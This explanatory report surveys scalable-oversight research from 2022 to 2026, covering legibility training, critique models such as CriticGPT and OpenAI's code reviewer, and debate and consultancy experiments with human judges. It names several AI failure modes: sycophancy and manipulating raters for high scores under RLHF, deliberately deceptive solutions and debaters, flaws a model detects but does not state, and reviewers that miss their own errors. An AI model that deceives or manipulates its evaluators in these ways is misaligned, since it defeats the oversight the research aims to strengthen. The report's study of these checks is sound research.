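# Legible outputs or stronger checkers: what AI labs and safety institutes pursued from 2022 to 2026

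## Two ways to help a weak checker judge a strong model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgments. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This works only to the extent that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they miss a false claim in a fluent summary, the training rewards that claim, and the model learns to write answers that look good but aren't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives misleading information and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) as examples of what such feedback can produce.

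Models' work becomes harder to judge as they take on harder tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can directly judge a decision on economic policy or the way a system manages the security of a large computer network, and waiting years for the outcome would make learning very slow. Developers then use something they can measure, such as reported user satisfaction, and a model trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the simpler example of an AI system that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need so long to verify it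 that a single rating would cost too much. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and use the same name for the methods meant to solve it.

A developer can help a weak checker judge a strong model by changing the model's output or by strengthening the checker. The first approach is to train the model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using small language models as the checkers. They call such answers legible and compare them to the written opinions that we ask of courts so that others can examine a decision. Legibility is narrower than transparency. A reader may learn little from a model's legible solution about the computation that produced it, just as a reader can check a clear proof line by line without knowing how its writer found it.

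Strengthening the checker means leaving the answer unchanged and giving the judge AI help. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight, and this report uses the term for all such methods. The simplest form is a critique model, which points out flaws in another model's output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind it, that judging the help must be easier than judging the original work, as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. In the contract example, a critique model would direct the lawyer to a few suspect lines to read instead of the whole document. But a critique can be wrong in ways the judge misses, so debate adds an opponent who can answer the critic.

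These methods are closer to a spectrum than to two separate categories. Legibility training mainly changes the output, though OpenAI's experiment trained the checker as well. A critique model serves almost entirely to help the checker. Debate falls in between, but nearer to helping the checker. The exchange informs the judge, but the verdict also rewards or penalises the model that gave the answer, so that model learns to give answers it can defend.

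The two groups disagree about more than emphasis. Shah and colleagues distinguish amplified oversight from having AI systems write explanations that people can understand, because such explanations may be convincing but written in bad faith. They want a procedure whose rules give some reason to expect the truth to win. Kirchner and colleagues also took this danger seriously and trained their checker partly on solutions written to deceive it.

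The organisations rarely presented the two approaches as rivals, and often pursued both. Kirchner and colleagues describe their method as a candidate for scalable oversight, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, co-wrote both their paper and the 2022 paper on critiques. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, training an aligned model starts with amplified oversight. The plan also lists, among design choices worth studying, having AI systems produce explanations of their actions that humans approve of. The contrast is therefore this report's way of interpreting the work of four organisations: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Here, a bet is a research direction that an organisation backed publicly with papers, staff, money or a stated plan, and one organisation can hold several bets at once.

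### Debate and amplification in 2018

The idea of strengthening the checker is older than the language models that made it practical. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The game follows this single line of dispute, leaving out beaches and weather, until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess. One line can be enough because each debater attacks the opponent's weakest point, so an answer that survives strong opposition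 also gives evidence about the arguments that nobody made. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treated as a question for experiment. Its own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that they revealed. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, whereas the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The debate result fell to 74.4% without a rule that the liar must commit to one false digit at the start. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) asked whether lying is still harder than refuting a lie when statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

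Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in the same year. In this method, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer unaided, so each round of training starts from a slightly more capable assistant. The researchers tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in place of the person, so the tests did not show whether people can split up real problems this way.

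Complexity theory, which classes problems by the time and memory they require, gives one reason to prefer a debate to a well-written answer. A checker with limited time who reads a finished solution can handle problems in the class NP, where a correct solution has a proof short enough to check. Kirchner and colleagues place their own training closest to this case. Debate between perfect players reaches a class called PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed by most theorists to be far larger. Irving and colleagues illustrate the gain with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half again, and so on until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that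 one number, whereas checking the total directly would mean testing every number in the range. Irving and colleagues call the link to complexity theory only an analogy. It assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge follows an exact rule, and human judges are less exact.

### Completeness and soundness

Each of these methods needs two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Completeness means that the checker accepts correct work, and soundness means that it rejects wrong work, including wrong work designed to pass. A method needs both because a checker could achieve perfect completeness by approving everything, or perfect soundness by rejecting everything.

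Kirchner and colleagues include both properties in their definition of checkable output. They require soundness only against writers from the same model family as the one being trained, since those are the models whose answers the checker will judge. In practice, they accept high rates instead of perfection and test the checker against a limited set of attacks.

Soundness and completeness conflict when the checker is human. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a reviewer who makes mistakes and rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. One of its examples is a conference schedule that supposedly contains no conflicts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one. If the reviewer makes no errors, checking one randomly chosen requirement finds the fault 5% of the time, and ten such checks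 find it about 40% of the time. But if the reviewer carries out each check correctly only 98% of the time, a schedule with no faults is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of passing ten checks. More checking therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness, and an assistant who urges the reviewer to recheck line after line can have the same effect.

### Why ground-truth labels matter

Legibility training has so far needed ground-truth labels, which are trusted correct answers that a developer can score outputs against. OpenAI's experiment used school mathematics problems with known answers. The training used those answers both to teach the checker which solutions were right and to decide which solutions to reward. Without them, the procedure would have had no independent way of distinguishing a clear, correct solution from a merely convincing one.

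The method's dependence on an answer key limits what it has shown. A developer with a key can already train for correctness, so legibility mainly helps the people who later have to decide whether to trust an answer. Scalable oversight is hardest where no key exists. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is less relevant to fields where labels are too hard or too expensive to collect. They suggest that a model trained to write legibly on problems with known answers might also do so on problems without them, but they trained on one dataset and did not test this.

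Debate and critiques are designed for the unlabelled tasks. In a debate, the judge's verdict supplies the reward, so no answer key is needed. Saunders and colleagues trained their main critique models on summaries of texts. People wrote example critiques and judged whether the models' critiques were valid. Amplification does not need labels either. But all three methods need people to judge the smaller question well, whether it is a single objection, the last statement of a debate or a subquestion, and nothing guarantees that they will.

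Researchers still need known answers to test whether a method works. In the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled images before the debates began, and they assigned one debater the true label and the other a false one. Success on such questions shows that the method can recover answers the experimenters already had. Applying either debate or legibility training to questions without known answers remains an extrapolation. Debate needs the labels only for the test, though, while OpenAI's legibility training needed them for the training itself.

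### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the two approaches can help and what drawbacks they can have. A model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. Its checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so one in ten accepted answers is wrong.

Either approach might cut the share of wrong answers the checker accepts from 40% to 10%. Legibility training might do this by making errors easier to see, and a critique model by pointing them out. If nothing else changed, only 2 of 74 accepted answers would be wrong with either approach.

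Each approach also has a typical drawback. Training a model to be legible as well as correct may make it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They take the idea from Leike (2022), whose *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes performance taxes, the performance lost to alignment compared with an unaligned baseline. Suppose the legibility tax reduces the number of correct answers from 80 to 70. An assistant may raise false alarms about sound work. Suppose these reduce the share of correct answers the checker accepts from 90% without the assistant to 80% with it.

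| Invented case | Correct answers out of 100 | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaided checker | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Better detection at no cost | 80 | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Legibility training with a tax | 70 | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |
| AI assistant with false alarms | 80 | 64 | 2 | 3.0% |

The assistant does better here only because the invented tax is large. With a tax of two points, which would leave 78 correct answers, legibility training would also reach about 3.0%. The tax in this example causes the model to make ten more mistakes, which the checker then has to judge. The assistant's false alarms leave the model as accurate as before, but they lead the checker to reject 16 correct answers instead of 8, which may matter a good deal if each one took an expert's time to review.

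AI help can also make the checker too trusting, a failure the table leaves out. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. Unaided committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. They often erred on different items, with the committees right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the total, so people and models could correct some of each other's mistakes. Yet when raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 percentage points on those Sonnet got right. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish what the assistance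 caused. A list of candidate answers also differs from a critique or a debate. Still, if an assistant made the checker in the example defer in this way, more than the original eight wrong answers could get through.

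## OpenAI trains models to write critiques, 2022 to 2024

Critique models became part of OpenAI's public strategy in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described three ways the company hoped to align its AI systems, or make them follow human intent: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI outputs, and training them to do alignment research.

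The pillars depend on each other. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected models to take on work in which people could not find every flaw, such as writing a large codebase or a scientific paper. AI help with evaluation would allow people to give feedback on such work and would help them supervise AI systems doing alignment research. OpenAI wanted such systems because it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and it hoped they would find better methods faster than people could.

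The three researchers based this last step on their belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance, so human researchers could spend more and more of their time reviewing work that AI systems had done. They gave no experimental evidence for this belief. Two months earlier, Leike and Wu had co-written the critique paper by Saunders and colleagues, which includes a counterexample. Someone judging a proposal on climate change may have to answer hard economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. Splitting up the evaluation then produces no parts that are easier to evaluate. If much of alignment research is like this, better critics would not be enough to make the plan work.

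OpenAI's main direction for assisted evaluation was recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018. A developer first trains assistants on evaluation tasks that people can judge, then uses them to help people judge harder tasks, including the training of further assistants. OpenAI had a few examples of the first step. One model wrote chapter summaries so that people who had not read a book could judge a summary of the whole. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links so that people could check factual claims. A third wrote critiques. OpenAI grouped all three under assistance, but the quotes and links are closer to legibility than to amplified oversight, because they make the answer itself easier to check.

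The 2022 plan also listed ways it could fail. An assistant might amplify its own subtle biases or vulnerabilities, and a model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be dangerous if it was not aligned.

In July 2023, OpenAI committed a new team to the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead the team. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more capable systems. The first method listed was AI-assisted evaluation, which would provide a training signal for tasks that people find hard to judge. OpenAI paired this with research on generalisation, meaning how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they cannot. It also planned to search separately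 for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and to run tests on deliberately misaligned models.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues had supplied the plan's main evidence that critiques help. They used topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text. OpenAI paid labellers to write and rate examples, and they produced more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, including short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. One question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

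The researchers used supervised learning, training their models to imitate human examples. They collected the examples in rounds. Labellers first wrote summaries to train a model, then wrote critiques of that model's summaries, and later judged a newer model's critiques. The final model learned to summarise, detect whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw and rewrite the summary in response. Because the researchers trained one model on all these tasks, the critic had at least as much information as the summariser it was checking.

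To test the critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. On the model's own summaries, they found a flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, though labellers found more serious errors as well.

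A longer list of flaws could mean that labellers were accepting bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and later check whether others had found it. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with assistance (each figure is uncertain by about 5 percentage points). The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest. The planted-flaw result is better evidence than the 50% figure, because the experimenters knew what there was to find. However, labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws when they had eight critiques to read. The conditions also favoured assistance, since the passages were long and labellers were told to read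 only as much as they needed.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries but in more than 30% of the best models'. The models' ability to critique improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, which amplified oversight needs if critics are to keep up with the models they check. Saunders and colleagues cautioned that this trend was less clear on artificial tasks, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. Their best model's critiques were also much less helpful than human ones.

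### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can help people only with flaws it points out. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect more flaws than they described by comparing how well the models generated answers, discriminated between better and worse ones, and critiqued them.

Saunders and colleagues measured generation, discrimination and critiquing by the quality of the answers each would select. For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model produced two answers to the same question, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged which critique had found the worse problem, and the researchers kept the other answer. If the model's own estimates select better answers than its critiques do, the model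 detects something about quality that the critiques do not convey. Saunders and colleagues call this difference in answer quality the critique-discrimination gap.

OpenAI researchers found that models' estimates of whether an answer was flawed did better than their written critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle. Critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the results, concluded that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

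That reading is plausible, but the gap does not prove it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be poor, so it could predict a flaw without having identified one. On the other hand, the gap on summaries appeared even though the method slightly favoured critiques, since people checked each one and a critic could gain from a lucky guess.

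### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

People needed at most about ten minutes to check one of these summaries, so the experiment was an easy test for a method intended for hard tasks. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded shortly before the paper appeared. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. They chose code partly because people can often establish whether a reported bug is real, and partly because an AI system doing alignment research would probably write a lot of code.

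To produce most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as though they had found it in a review. In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but the edited version returns the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

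Inserting bugs let McAleese and colleagues train critics without ground-truth labels for the original task. Kirchner and colleagues' legibility training, from the same year, needed correct answers to the problems, but this method needed only a person who could insert an error and describe it exactly. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to look for than when the code was unmodified. Critics trained only on unmodified code also did much worse in automated tests. However, training on inserted bugs teaches the critic about the kinds of errors that people think of inserting.

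The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF procedure. The critic wrote several critiques of the same code, and a contractor rated each one on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it raised trivial or nonexistent problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

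A search procedure improved the critiques further at the point of use. Its purpose was to manage a conflict between recall, the share of real bugs that a critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. The search makes CriticGPT begin each comment by quoting part of the code. It samples four versions of the first comment and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then samples four continuations of each, keeps the best two again, and repeats this until it has completed four rounds. The result is 4 candidate critiques from the first round and 8 from each of the other three, or 28 in total. The search selects the candidate with the highest value of:

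reward-model score + (length modifier × number of quoted passages)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. If the length modifier adds 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, and the search selects the shorter critique. If it adds 0.3, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9, and the search selects the longer one. Changing the modifier therefore let OpenAI choose how many false alarms to accept without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because it was too expensive to collect data and train a model separately for each one.

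### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. But these bugs resembled the ones in its training data. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

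| Comparison on naturally occurring errors | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The 63% in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), refers to the last comparison. The first comparison happens to produce almost the same number.

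The human reviewers reported a median of five years' work with Python, spent about 50 minutes on a typical example and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They describe these reviewers as typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and think some other people could surely have beaten the models. The comparison therefore shows that critic models could improve OpenAI's existing rating process, but not that they outperform expert programmers.

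People who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. They mostly filtered its comments, deleting them often and adding new ones less often. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented problems but were no more comprehensive.

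Some of the false alarms would have been hard to recognise. On a short encryption program, CriticGPT made several confident comments about security, and at least one described a bug that did not exist. While the critic prevented some errors, OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes gave wrong ratings after seeing invented problems. McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate of invented problems quite high after training.

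CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while McAleese and colleagues mention no such selection for the 6%. A critique may also persuade a reviewer to mark down an answer that deserved its rating. Still, CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in the training data that the first raters had missed.

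The code experiments also complicated the 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that models could detect flaws in summaries without stating them in critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify code as sabotaged or not. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's judgement is therefore a poor measure of everything a model can detect, because a critic may find a flaw that the classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues left for later work the question of how much a critic detects but does not state.

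### Contest code, long tasks and scattered errors

The clearest negative result came when McAleese and colleagues tested whether critics help people reach correct judgements. For each of a set of difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the automatic tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference.

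This experiment matters because it measured accuracy directly, while the main experiments measured which critiques people preferred and whether the critiques mentioned a known bug. Neither of those measures shows that a person who reads the critique will reach the right verdict. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, while the critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt to find the fault. More attempts might have helped. But scalable oversight is meant for tasks like these, where a system puts far more effort into producing work than a checker can put into reviewing it.

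The experiments also used short snippets of code that fit into one answer, whereas software usually consists of many files that depend on each other. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage, which suits an error in a single place. The experiments did not cover serious bugs that arise from interactions between parts that each look correct. OpenAI warned that an answer could be so complex that even an expert with a critic could not evaluate it. McAleese and colleagues thought that methods with several exchanges, such as debate, might be substantially stronger than a single critique.

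McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether critic-assisted ratings improved ChatGPT itself. The ideal experiment would train one model with these ratings and another without, then compare their code, but this was too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They noted that it might not, because a critic could replace the varied mistakes of many raters with one consistent mistake, which a model would learn more easily.

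### From critic to code reviewer

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to add critics like CriticGPT to the process in which people rate ChatGPT's answers. Its most detailed later account, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025), describes different uses. It reports on a code reviewer trained as part of Codex, OpenAI's line of coding models. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the paper describes as an influence on its methods but unsuitable "for deployment in practice". The Codex reviewer can run code and read the whole repository that contains it, while CriticGPT was restricted to isolated snippets. These abilities helped the reviewer catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

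Trębacz and colleagues also report that OpenAI uses automated checks to train models that write code. These checks can be oversensitive because their false alarms don't waste a programmer's time, and they can use extra information about the task. An automated check can supply the training signal itself, whereas the critics of 2022 and 2024 helped a person give a rating. Human judgements are still important in OpenAI's other training. In March 2026, Sodhi, Li and colleagues described reward models trained on millions of human preferences as the predominant mechanism in RLHF, in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*.

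A reviewer for working programmers has to avoid false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct comment saves 30 minutes, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct then saves 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes on average. At 20%, the result is 6 − 5 − 8 = −7 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out, even though one in five such comments describes a real bug. OpenAI accepted lower recall for this reason. Such a reviewer is a useful assistant but gives weaker assurance that code is safe, because it holds back some correct warnings.

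By December 2025 the reviewer checked every pull request, or proposed code change, inside OpenAI. As of October it also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That figure indicates many comments were useful, but it does not cover bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also warned that teams might treat a review with no comments as proof that code was safe.

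The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so the reviewer might miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. On pull requests that Codex had written entirely, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% on those that people had written. Trębacz and colleagues took the similar rates as a sign that oversight was not weakening, but acknowledged that they had no clean measure. This evidence is weak because a bug that both the generator and the reviewer miss produces no comment and so affects neither rate. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in people's code, and the number it found in Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time.

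OpenAI's current documentation, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, also describes a dedicated security review. The reviewer may also have gained authority inside the company. A September 2026 headline on the news aggregator Four Signals, *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026), suggests this, but the evidence is second-hand.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for sharing code, has since tested newer models on changes that often span several files. Its ReviewBench uses 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories to measure how many known issues a reviewer finds and how many of its reports are valid, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the best arrangement with a single model caught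 61.3% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review. Combining OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised this to 66.2%, which still left about a third of the critical bugs undetected.

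## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge, 2022 to 2026

McAleese and colleagues thought a debate might help people judge hard code where a single critique had not. By then, other researchers had spent two years testing whether debate helps a judge at all. Most of them worked at New York University (NYU), Anthropic, University College London or Google DeepMind, and their teams overlapped. Samuel Bowman, who held posts at both NYU and Anthropic, co-wrote five of these studies, so the evidence comes from fewer independent groups than institutions.

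### The sandwiching design

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the judge cannot answer but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task on which a model's ability could fall between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and discredited claims. If a method keeps passing the experts' inspection, people have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can check.

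Anthropic tried the design first. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) simplified it by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. People recruited by the data-labelling company Surge AI chatted with an Anthropic model, with no debate, and then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, mostly short stories in these experiments. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the roughly 5,000 words it referred to.

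Participants working alone answered 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the reading questions correctly. The model alone scored 65.6% and 66.9% with the best prompting the researchers tried. Participants who used the model scored 75.4% and 76.8%, better than either alone but well below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%.

The participants got these gains by cross-examining the model. On exam questions, some asked about each answer option separately and restarted the conversation each time, so that the model could not build on an earlier mistake. On the reading questions, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked it up. They also became too confident. When a weighted vote of the participants gave answers the highest confidence, 99%, those answers were right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on reading questions.

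Two design choices limit what the experiment can show. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task for outperforming the model without help. Sandwiching requires judges who need help, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding those who don't makes it harder to notice when help fails. They concluded that researchers could study oversight with existing models, but did not claim that plain conversation would be enough to oversee more capable ones.

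### Written arguments about short stories

The first tests of debate with QuALITY questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect one. Judges who saw both arguments and could briefly scan the passage did no better than those without the arguments. The researchers, from NYU and Stony Brook University, suspected that a debate needs an exchange, so they added a second round in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

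Professional writers supplied the counter-arguments. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured a group of people. The correct answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect answer was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the incorrect answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

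The researchers chose the sixteen judges for their performance in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges always saw short extracts that the writers had selected from the passage, and in one condition they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. They answered 72.2% of the questions correctly with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong, but this tendency disappeared when the researchers rewarded them more for abstaining when unsure. Poor writing probably does not explain the result, since reviewers rated the quality of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

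The baseline was demanding because it included the extracts, which the single-turn study had already found to improve accuracy. The experiment therefore measured only what arguments add for someone who already has the relevant quotations and a few minutes with the text. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but left open whether it would help with highly technical tasks.

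### Human debaters against a single consultant

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), by a team from NYU, the AI company Cohere and Anthropic, reported a positive result with questions from the same collection. The judge could not read the story and saw only the two debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

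After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. At the end, the judge's score was:

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continued twice and then gave the correct answer a probability of 90% would score −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25, while one who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

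The researchers also introduced a new baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge received a similar amount of text. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the human rater cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned to defend both. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also has the same structure as ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept what one model tells them.

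Nineteen people, including twelve members of the NYU debate team, served as debaters and judges. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opposing debater would have a strong incentive to supply.

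Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it was a dishonest consultant (87%) than an honest one (74%). It also repeated itself, and more than a third of the material it quoted in debates had appeared before.

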